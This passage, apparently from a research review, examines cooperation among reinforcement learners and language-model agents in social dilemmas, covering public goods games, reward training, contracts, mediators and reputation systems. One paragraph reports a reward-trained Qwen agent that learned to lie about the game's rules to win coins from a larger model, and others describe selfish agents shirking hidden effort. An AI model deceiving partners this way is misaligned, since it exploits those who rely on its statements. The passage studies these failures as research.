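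If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40(1 − p), which is 36 units when the risk p is 10 per cent and 4 when it is 90 per cent. Meeting the target is therefore worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half, and when p is zero any contribution is wasted.

Four of the five models contributed close to 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when there was no risk. The researchers then replaced the original prompt, which said that the group "must" reach the target, with neutral wording. In another version, they added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per agent.

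| Model | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a selfish goal, most of the models stopped contributing when there was no risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed the same amount at 10 per cent risk as at 90 per cent. In separate questions under the original prompt, both had mostly identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk. A very cautious agent might reasonably contribute when the risk is small, but caution can't explain the contributions at zero risk.

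Huynh and colleagues describe this behaviour as a default. The models seem to divide the target equally and contribute their share, whether or not there is anything to gain. This can look like successful cooperation when copies of one model play together, but it can fail when a different model joins. Qwen3-235B usually contributed for nine rounds and then gave nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups always reached it.

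### When more reasoning means less cooperation

If models cooperate by default, more reasoning may lead them to stop. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a single-round, four-player public goods game.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, the model cooperated 96 per cent of the time when it answered immediately. It cooperated much less when it first reasoned step by step, and asking it to reconsider its decision reduced cooperation by 57.7 per cent. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found a similar difference between models in a public goods game where players could enforce norms. Traditional models cooperated about as well as people, while models trained to reason at length often became free-riders.

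In a single round, this is correct selfish reasoning, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma, and more foresight would not change it. Tewolde and colleagues also found that recent models tend to defect in one-shot games. If there is a mistake, it is in the agent's goal, since a developer who wanted the agent to serve the group has instead produced one that calculates its own advantage.

A renewable resource gives a better test, because restraint there can benefit even a selfish agent. If extra reasoning only makes models better at pursuing their own interests, it should help them preserve the resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this at the slowest refill rate, measuring how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it refills fastest. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46 to 10 per cent. GPT's went from 39 to 46 per cent and Grok's stayed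 at 58 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant.

Reasoning can correct a failure of foresight, as it apparently did for Gemini, but it can also reveal a selfish incentive that the agent would have overlooked if it had answered quickly. Which effect is stronger depends on the game and the model. Agents free-ride in one-shot games mostly because they gain from it. Poor foresight or mistrust better explains why they drained the energy reserve, since they ended up short of power themselves.

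### Large groups and successful selfishness

Even if a model cooperates by default, its users may tell it not to. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens when users copy whichever instructions earn the most. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, some with a selfish attitude and some with a collective one. They then had each model turn its strategies into code, so they could run groups of up to 256 players without consulting a model at every move.

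In the main simulation, 512 users each chose a model and an attitude. Their agents played in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more. The table shows the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0 per cent, the worst total the group could get, to 100 per cent, the best.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
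| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Group size matters in the public goods game because a contributor loses more in a larger group. Each contribution of 1 is doubled and split equally among the group. In a group of 4, the contributor gets back 0.5 and so loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03 and loses nearly the whole contribution. Willis and colleagues add that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and such groups do well enough for others to copy them.

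A large population can help cooperation even if large groups harm it. Huynh and colleagues also simulated copying, but they kept groups at six players and varied the size of the population from which those groups came. When the whole population was a single group, copying favoured the model that contributed least, because a player that contributes less always ends up ahead of the others in its own group. At 90 per cent risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, agents also competed with members of other groups, some of which had failed, and copying favoured Gemini's equal-share strategy at moderate and high risk.

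When users in these simulations copy higher earners, behaviour spreads according to what it earns the individual. This resembles an independent learner's update, although no model is retrained. The models' knowledge about cooperation doesn't prevent this, because users can choose the selfish instruction.

### Rewarding each model for its own score

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Piche and colleagues at Mila and the University of Montreal, tested what happens when developers train language models directly on their own rewards. It used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

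- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with the letters A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both can see all the values. If their claims exceed the supply, they share the items in proportion to what they claimed.
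- **Trust-and-Split**, in which two players divide ten coins after exchanging one message each. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other.

In Trust-and-Split, the players do best if they report their hands honestly and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins. That player gets 100 and the other gets nothing, but the winner varies from round to round, so each averages 50. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. A player with the losing hand who claims everything therefore gains only 5, while its partner loses 50.

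Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a policy gradient method. The method compares each game's return with the average from other games that started from the same random conditions, and makes choices that led to above-average returns more likely. Each model played against its own latest version, and each side received reward only for its own score.

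All the models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than it would have from mutual defection, then lost that advantage during training. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling back to it. The Llama and Gemma models started badly in those games and became greedy without first outperforming greedy play.

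In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents usually told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins anyway. They had the information they needed to cooperate, but failed to because the training method could not detect any reason to give up coins.

Impatience doesn't explain this either. With these prisoner's dilemma payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least one half, and the researchers used 0.9. They also report that it made no difference whether the number of rounds was fixed or random, so the agents were probably not reasoning back from a known last round. The explanation that fits best is the earlier one for small networks, that each player's update treats its partner's moves as given.

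### What Advantage Alignment changed

The researchers then added the Advantage Alignment term described earlier, which favours helping a partner when the interaction has gone well and harming the partner when it has gone badly. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way eight times in each game, partly against older versions of itself. The table shows average payoffs per round. Where the two players differ, the first number is the payoff of the player named first.

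| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The cooperative agents in the last row show why it isn't enough to make a model generous. Piche and colleagues trained them in Trust-and-Split on the sum of both players' rewards. They averaged 49.9 with each other, close to the maximum, but lost most of that when paired with a greedy partner. The Advantage Alignment agents earned somewhat less together but lost little to greedy partners. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators to some extent.

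In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other, defected against an opponent that always defected, and resumed cooperating when their partner did. Instructing the untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced similar behaviour in that game, but not reliable cooperation in the two splitting games.

Tests with parts of the method removed support the explanation about partners' learning. Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every run of every game, even though they still trained against older versions of themselves. Weis and colleagues had found that training with a varied mix of partners could be enough for small networks to learn to cooperate, but their mix included random strategies. Older copies of a model that is becoming greedy may not vary enough.

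The method isn't dependable yet. In each of the splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. Training also requires access to both players' rewards, which competing companies might not share. With the same settings on a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text.

A final experiment shows that a cooperative model risks being exploited by a trained one. Piche and colleagues used the ordinary method to train a Qwen agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model went along with it. When they trained a new agent with the same selfish method against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned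 to cooperate, because this partner responded to greed, so cooperating earned more reward.

### Which premises still hold

Language models most clearly weaken the premise about discovery, because they can think of cleaning a river together without several agents first doing so by accident. They often cooperate from the first move, and in GovSim they can propose a catch limit in their first conversation. They also weaken the premise about late consequences, because they can work out from the rules how a lake's fish stock will change without having watched it collapse. That premise still partly holds, because models that answer questions about the future correctly may ignore those answers when they act, and extra reasoning has not fixed this consistently.

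The premise that defection brings a higher immediate reward still holds, because the games set that reward however well informed the player is. Reasoning may even make the incentive easier to find. The premise about partners who are also learning holds too, and the experiments by Piche and colleagues are the strongest evidence for it. Their models already had cooperative habits, and ordinary reward training removed them.

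This moves the difficulty from finding cooperation to maintaining it. It also limits what a language model's good behaviour can show about selfish agents. A model that contributes its share when the risk is zero isn't cooperating out of self-interest. Its developers have in effect given it different preferences, which is one of the remedies the argument allows for. Those preferences can disappear when a user asks the model to be selfish or a company trains it for profit. Most of the 2026 studies used smaller, cheaper models, so stronger ones may act on their forecasts more reliably. But a better forecast protects the group only where restraint also benefits the agent making the forecast.

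## Contracts and mediators

A binding contract can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent. The agents agree in advance that certain actions will trigger payments between them, and a mechanism outside the original game enforces those payments.

### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players sign a contract under which a player that defects against a cooperator pays it 1.5. With the payoffs used so far, the game becomes:

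| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, a lone defector collects 3 but pays half of it to the cooperator. Cooperating then earns a player 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice, because a player gives up 1 by cooperating. Both players would sign, since with the contract they both cooperate and get 2 each, with no payment due, instead of the 1 each gets without it.

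The contract also changes what an independent learner learns. As before, let x and y be the probabilities that A and B cooperate. The contract adds 1.5(x − y) to A's earlier expected payoff of 1 + 2y − x, which becomes

1 + 0.5x + 0.5y.

A now earns more by raising x, and B by raising y. The learning rule is the same one that led both agents to defect before.

The contract addresses every premise of the argument. Defection no longer gives a higher immediate payoff, so the agents do not need patience, and the contract would work even with a discount factor of 0. An agent that tries cooperating alone gets 1.5 instead of 1 in the same round, so it does not have to wait for its partner to try cooperating too. Cooperating is also the better choice at every stage of the partner's learning, so it does not matter that the partner is learning, and the agents do not have to discover reciprocity.

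In a game like Harvest, a contract can also turn a distant loss into an immediate one. In the earlier example, picking one apple leaves the group of twenty with ten fewer apples later, so the picker gains 1 apple and eventually loses only half an apple. Suppose a contract makes the picker give half an apple to each of the other nineteen as soon as it picks. It is then 8.5 apples worse off within one step, which is soon enough to influence even a very short-sighted learner.

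With a contract, the learner no longer needs to trace the late loss to the picks that caused it, but whoever writes the contract does. They don't need to know the exact loss, since any penalty above one apple would deter the picker. If the contract penalised the wrong picks, however, the agents would give up apples without preventing the loss.

### What the theorem guarantees

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) study Markov games in which agents can voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions set in advance. They prove that if every agent can observe the full state of the game and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' policies would remain best replies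 to each other from any point in the game, so no agent relies on a threat it would not carry out.

The folk theorem is a weaker result because it shows that patient agents can sustain cooperation but leaves permanent mutual defection as an equilibrium too. With contracts, the bad equilibria disappear because the agent that offers the contract is selfish.

Suppose A proposes a contract and B can only accept or refuse. If B refuses, both defect and get 1 each. B will therefore accept any terms that leave it with more than 1, and A keeps the rest of the total. A does best when that total is as large as possible, so it proposes a contract under which both cooperate and produce 4 between them.

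Contracts can fail if any of these conditions is missing. If the rules capped payments at 0.8, for example, a player would still gain 0.2 by defecting, and no permitted contract would help. If agents could not see what had happened, they could not tell when a payment was due. Haupt and colleagues show that richer sets of contracts raise welfare even when agents observe only part of the state, but their guarantee of the best outcome requires full observation. If nobody enforced the transfers, a defector would keep its payoff of 3.

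### Learning to sign

Learning agents may not reach the equilibria that a theorem describes. Haupt and colleagues tested contracts in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and the use of a common resource. Cleanup and Harvest represent the last two kinds of problem. In Cleanup, a contract could make the other agents pay an agent for removing waste. In Harvest, it could make an agent pay the rest of the group for picking an apple where few are left. But agents that can sign contracts have to explore the contracts as well as the game, which caused problems in training.

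Contracts create a new version of the discovery problem. At the start of training, an agent doesn't know how to act under any contract. Signing an agreement to pay for cleaning brings it nothing if no agent has learned to clean, so it may learn to refuse contracts before it has seen a good one work. Many contracts are also useless. If the payment in the prisoner's dilemma could be anything from 0 to 3, a third of the possible contracts would leave defection as the better choice. Allowing a wider range of contracts makes a good agreement possible but gives the agents more to search through.

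Haupt and colleagues reduce this difficulty by training the agents in two stages. The agents first practise the game under many different contracts, and only then learn which ones to propose and accept. By then they know how everyone will behave under a contract, so they can tell what it is worth. This resembles the reward randomization described earlier and has the same practical drawback, that somebody has to organise the training of all the agents. Selfish learners may well sign good contracts, but these experiments give little reason to think that they would learn to do so unaided.

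### Why gifts are not enough

Gifting is a simpler approach that lets agents give each other reward whenever they like. It requires no agreement and no way to enforce promises.

Letting agents give each other rewards does not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B has cooperated and A considers giving B a reward of 1.5 in return. The gift would lower A's payoff by 1.5 and couldn't change what B has already done, so a selfish learner will learn to stop giving. Rewarding cooperation with a gift is itself an act of cooperation, and agents have the same reasons to avoid it. If the game repeats, giving can be worthwhile, but only when the partner responds to it, and independent learners rarely learn to respond.

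Willis and colleagues mention two earlier studies of gifting, one in commons dilemmas and one in coordination games. Coordination games are the easier case. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already stable, so gifts would only have to last until the agents reached it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would have to continue forever.

A binding promise may fail to produce mutual cooperation if only one side makes it. Suppose A commits itself to paying B 1.5 for cooperating, and B promises nothing. B now cooperates, because against a defector it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A still prefers to defect against a partner that cooperates, so the two end up with 1.5 each. This is better than mutual defection but less than the 2 each they would get if both were bound. Tewolde and colleagues cite work by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie on how one-sided commitments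 to pay can fail in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator makes cooperation possible without any payments. It is a third party that chooses actions for any player willing to delegate to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Consider a mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on a player's behalf if that player is the only one to delegate. Each player can still ignore the mediator and act directly:

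| | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates directly** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects directly** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player A never does worse by delegating than by acting directly, and if player B also delegates, A does better than it would by defecting. The mediator removes the fear of being exploited, because it will not cooperate with a defector. It also removes the incentive for greed, because a player that does not delegate cannot exploit one that does.

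Mutual defection remains an equilibrium here, since a player who delegates alone earns the same as by defecting. But if B delegates with probability q and otherwise defects, A earns 1 + q by delegating and 1 by defecting, so any experimenting by B gives A a reason to delegate. In a stag hunt, by contrast, an agent that tries cooperating alone lowers its own payoff.

The incentive to delegate is weaker in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game, a mediator that contributes only when everyone delegates gives each player an extra 0.5 if both others delegate. When players delegate half the time, the average gain is 0.125. At that rate, all nine others in a group of ten would delegate together only once in 512 rounds on average, so the learners would again depend on a rare coincidence. A mediator that required fewer participants would be easier to discover, but it would let some players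 stay out and free-ride.

### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues ran the first comparison of several such mechanisms with the same agents. They used six language-model agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximise its own points and ran every combination of agents three times, collecting more than 50,000 decisions.

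Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described at the start. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Each player wants to name a number just below the other's, so selfish reasoning leads both down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If the second player keeps the returns on a full investment, that player gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

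The mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners changed every round. Agents saw their new partner's recent record and, in a second version, the records of that partner's earlier partners as well.
- **Mediation.** Each agent designed a mediator, the agents voted, and each then chose whether to delegate to the winner.
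- **Contracts.** Each agent drafted a contract that moved points between players. The agents voted in the same way and then decided whether to accept the winner.

The table gives average payoffs per round across all the combinations.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If all defect* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| *If all cooperate* | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
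| No mechanism | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 |
| Reputation, wider records | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 |
| Mediation | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o often cooperated, and it did badly as a result. Across the four games, the agents gained an average of 7 per cent of what they could have gained by cooperating. Contracts raised this to 80 per cent and mediation to 70 per cent.

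Repetition came third at 59 per cent, though it did best of all in the trust game. It was much less effective with three players than with two. When partners changed from round to round, the figure fell to 32 per cent, and giving agents the wider records lowered it further, to 23 per cent. Agents facing new partners often defected in the first round. Later they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, whereas a reputation system depends on agents rewarding past cooperation.

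Theory does not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but that universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each. When the game repeats, cooperation requires a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation also requires access to the wider records. Universal defection survives even under their contracts, unlike those in the theorem by Haupt and colleagues, because the agents vote on proposals and may all reject the winner. The mechanisms differed in how easily the agents found the cooperative equilibrium. Once a sound contract is in force, an agent only has to notice that cooperating gives a higher payoff. Under repetition or reputation, it also has to predict how others will react later.

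Contracts sometimes worked less well than other mechanisms. In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, where hunting together paid 5, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged about 3.5 under contracts. Qwen did equally well with no mechanism, and both models solved the game under every other mechanism. The researchers suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, and this could matter more in games with longer rules.

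### What happens when successful agents spread

An average over an equal mix of models includes some that cooperate badly and some that others can exploit. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users move to whichever models earn the most. Each model began with an equal share, which then grew or shrank over 1,000 steps according to the model's payoff. The figures are percentages of the possible gain from cooperation.

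| | Equal mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Selection removed the few agents that cooperated when there was no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it removed those that didn't cooperate. GPT-4o, for example, often declined to delegate to a good mediator, sometimes on the grounds that it should stay unpredictable, and it lost ground to models that delegated. The researchers could not run this test on reputation, because its payoffs don't come from fixed pairings.

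These results favour repetition more than the first table suggests. Once the weaker players had gone, repetition did almost as well as contracts, even though it involves no payments and no third party. This is consistent with theory, since an 80 per cent chance of another round is well above the threshold of one half needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

However, selection here only changed the proportions of six existing models. No model learned anything new or was trained to find loopholes in contracts or exploit a cooperative partner. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, reward training produced a Qwen agent that lied about the rules. The selection results don't show how well contracts or mediators would work against such an agent.

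### How much reward agents must share

Agents can also sign a much simpler contract, in which each keeps a fixed share of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Willis and colleagues use this to measure how severe a dilemma is. If agent i earns Rᵢ and there are n agents, its reward after sharing is

sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest fraction of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. If s* is 1, they do not need to share anything. With n agents, the lowest possible value is 1/n, where every agent receives the group's average reward and so benefits from anything that raises the total.

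In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates under this scheme gains 2(1 − s) from its partner's higher reward and loses s of its own. The net gain, 2 − 3s, is positive as long as each player keeps less than two thirds of its own reward. In a public goods game with n agents, where contributions grow by a factor k, the limit is k/n. If contributions double, agents in a group of 4 can keep up to half of what they earn, while agents in a group of 64 can keep only about 3 per cent.

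These formulas do not apply to a game like Harvest, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by experiment. They trained agents on their own rewards, then made them share a little more at each stage and watched for the point where the group did as well as it ever would. In one of their two seven-player games, the results were:

| Share each agent kept | Group's average total reward |
|---|---|
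| 46% | 208 |
| 33% | 295 |
| 29% | 540 |
| 25% | 510 |
| 22% | 524 |

The self-interest level was therefore about 0.29, meaning that each agent kept about 29 per cent of its reward and gave roughly 12 per cent to each of the other six. The change was abrupt, as agents that kept a third of their rewards did little more than half as well as agents that kept slightly less.

Giving away 71 per cent of one's reward is a drastic remedy, even though each agent gets a similar amount back from the others. A contract that penalises particular actions can achieve the same thing without any transfers once everyone complies. Sharing has the big advantage that nobody has to observe or judge what anyone did, only count rewards. But it doesn't make delayed consequences arrive any sooner, so agents still face the credit assignment problem. This may partly explain the 71 per cent figure, as some groups might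 have needed extra sharing to make a distant benefit large enough to learn.

### When the contract misses something

Contracts that depend on actions work only as well as the agents can observe and describe those actions. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that these limits on observation and description leave a loss that no contract can remove. Suppose fish regrow quickly in some years and slowly in others, and the contract cannot depend on which kind of year it is. A high catch limit will deplete the lake in slow years, while a low one will leave fish that could safely be caught in fast years.

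Huang and colleagues' theorem states that welfare must fall short of the best possible level when contracts can't distinguish some relevant situations. The theorem assumes that, under any permitted contract, no equilibrium gives the best outcome in some situations, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a contract can cover everything relevant. Their experiments are more useful on the practical question of how often contracts miss something important.

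In one experiment, five language models played a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort under three sets of instructions. Each model chose whether to cooperate or defect and whether to put in high or low effort, but a contract could depend only on whether it cooperated. The table gives the models' average welfare scores, where 100 is best for the group.

| Instructions | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
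|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| No added goal | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise group's payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In a version of the game with hidden effort, agents under an enforced contract cooperated about 82 per cent of the time but reached a welfare score of only about 40, because selfish agents nominally cooperated but put in less effort. In the ordinary version, without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 points to 16, which was not statistically significant.

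Surprisingly, agents with no added goal (middle row) did as well under an unenforced agreement as under an enforced one. Defection remains dominant when nobody enforces a promise, which is why Tewolde and colleagues exclude non-binding talk from their mechanisms. These agents evidently kept their word anyway, another case of cooperation by default. The top row shows how much of this cooperation vanished when the instructions were selfish.

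Huang and colleagues conclude that developers must build agents that care about others' welfare. Such agents did extremely well in the experiment, but they had been told to maximise the group's payoff, so the result mostly confirms that they followed instructions. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit a group of them. Their narrower finding, that enforcement improves only the behaviour it covers, is more useful for understanding what selfish agents can achieve.

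### Who keeps the gains

An agreement that doubles the total can still leave one side with almost nothing extra. In the two-player version of the argument behind Haupt and colleagues' theorem, A makes a single offer that B can only accept or reject. A could keep the 1.5 penalty for defection and add a fee of 0.9 that B pays A every round. The fee doesn't depend on what either player does, so both still cooperate. A gets 2.9 and B gets 1.1, which B accepts because it would get only 1 by refusing.

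Tewolde and colleagues note this weakness, and their results include examples of lopsided agreements. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation yields. These averages varied widely between runs. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that mostly went away as selection removed the agents that occasionally defected.

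Letting a different agent make the offer each time would even out the gains on average. Giving both sides equal bargaining power brings back the problem of agents holding out for different terms, as in Bach or Stravinsky. A single proposer avoids this deadlock because the agents know in advance which of them will set the terms.

Larger groups face a further problem if a contract binds only those who sign it. In the three-player public goods game, suppose two agents sign and contribute while the third free-rides. The free-rider gets 2 and the signers get 1 each, no more than if nobody had contributed, so every agent would prefer to be the one that stays out. If the contract takes effect only when all three sign, an agent that refuses gets 1 instead of 1.5 and has a reason to join. Requiring unanimity solves the problem for three agents, but in a large group any one member can block the agreement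 by mistake or out of stubbornness.

### Who builds and enforces the system

In all these experiments, the program that ran the game also carried out the payments. Outside a simulation, somebody must be able to take reward from an agent that would rather keep it. Tewolde and colleagues add that some benefits cannot be transferred, or are worth less to the recipient than to the owner. A mediator does not need payments, but the players must trust it to follow its published plan, and it must be able to control their actions once they delegate to it.

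Selfish agents would have good reason to pay for enforcement if it were available. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 per round from the contract and should be willing to pay anything less than that to keep it. *Cooperation Through Rational Investments in Social Organization* works out when people facing such a dilemma would invest in contracts or long-term relationships, and its experiment found that both increase cooperation. Christoffersen's *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* treats contracts between artificial agents as software infrastructure that lets them commit themselves in advance. The experiments supply this infrastructure, so none of the agents in them had to build it.

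Agents have done better at writing the terms. *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence from dilemmas set in Minecraft that contracts help language-model agents. In the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, 94 per cent of the contracts agents drafted for the public goods game made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did. The figure for the prisoner's dilemma was 81 per cent. Contracts for the trust game were harder to write, and most models succeeded in only 50 to 67 per cent of attempts. Because the agents voted on the proposals, one good draft was often enough for the whole group.

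Those games have rules that fit in a few lines. Huang and colleagues also had agents negotiate contracts in a version of the GovSim fishing lake, where they drafted much worse contracts. When fish regrew at a known rate, enforced contracts lowered the group's total catch compared with having no contract, while unenforced ones raised it. The agents set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which the current contract was provably inefficient. Selfish agents tried to exceed the enforced limits in 28 per cent of rounds. Enforcement stopped them from taking the extra fish, but it also held everyone to limits that were too low.

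## Reputation and punishment as systems that must themselves be learned

Unlike an enforced contract, reputation and punishment leave the original payoffs unchanged. They make cooperation worthwhile only if other agents help those with a good record or give up some of their own reward to punish defectors, and learning agents must also learn to do this.

### How a reputation can repay cooperation

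Suppose agents meet a new partner every round, so they can't return favours directly, and each agent carries a public label, good or bad. A social norm is the rule that updates the label after each encounter. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, an agent becomes good by cooperating and bad by defecting. If agents cooperate only with partners labelled good, a defector keeps the payoff c that it would have given up by cooperating, but loses the benefit b that its next partner would have given it.

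Geng and colleagues work out when this deters Q-learners from defecting. If an agent sees its partner's label with probability q, and otherwise assumes it is good, cooperation is stable when

γq > c/b.

In the payoff table used so far, b is 2 and c is 1, so γq must be above one half. If agents see labels less than half the time, they cannot meet this condition, however patient they are.

Image scoring is flawed because an agent that refuses to help a bad partner is itself labeled bad. A norm called stern judging avoids this by giving a good label to agents that cooperate with good partners or defect against bad ones, and a bad label to agents that do the opposite.

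### Q-learners that ignored a good norm

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave Q-learners this norm. Ten agents played a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners, 200 encounters per episode for 10,000 episodes, and a central program assigned the labels. Cooperating gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up. By the formula above, a γ of 0.2 would have been enough to sustain cooperation, and the agents' γ was 0.99.

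The Q-learners still defected, and cooperation was about as rare as under a useless norm that labelled everyone bad. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours had predicted at least 70 per cent cooperation. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the Q-learners cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time.

The explanation is that a good label is worth nothing if nobody acts on it. Suppose a share x of partners cooperate with good agents, while the rest always defect. Cooperating with a good partner costs c now and brings b in the next round with probability x, so it pays only if

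γxb > c.

With these settings, x must be above about 20 per cent. Agents that start out acting at random ignore the labels, so x is effectively zero and each agent correctly learns to defect. Reputation turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium in which everyone uses the labels and a bad one in which nobody does. Ordinary learners often fail to reach the good equilibrium in a stag hunt, for the reasons given earlier.

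Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add fixed agents that always cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones. Cooperation jumped once these made up 20 per cent of the population, which is close to the threshold just calculated. (The match may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores exploration and they tried this at only one ratio of benefit to cost.)

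The other remedy was to base part of each agent's reward on how well its policy would do against itself. This raised cooperation to 75 per cent at best, because agents learned opposite meanings for the labels. Under stern judging, a population can cooperate by helping only those labelled good, or by helping only those labelled bad, in which case everyone keeps a bad label and gets help. Some agents learned the first rule and others the second, and the two groups failed to cooperate reliably. Combining both remedies raised cooperation to at least 90 per cent with only 5 per cent fixed agents, because the fixed agents settle what the labels mean.

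All of this relied on a central program to apply the norm. When the agents had to judge one another, with no reward for judging well, they went back to defecting. Making half the population fixed agents raised cooperation among the learners to only 30 per cent. Adding the altered reward raised it to 80 per cent.

### Why some later Q-learners did better

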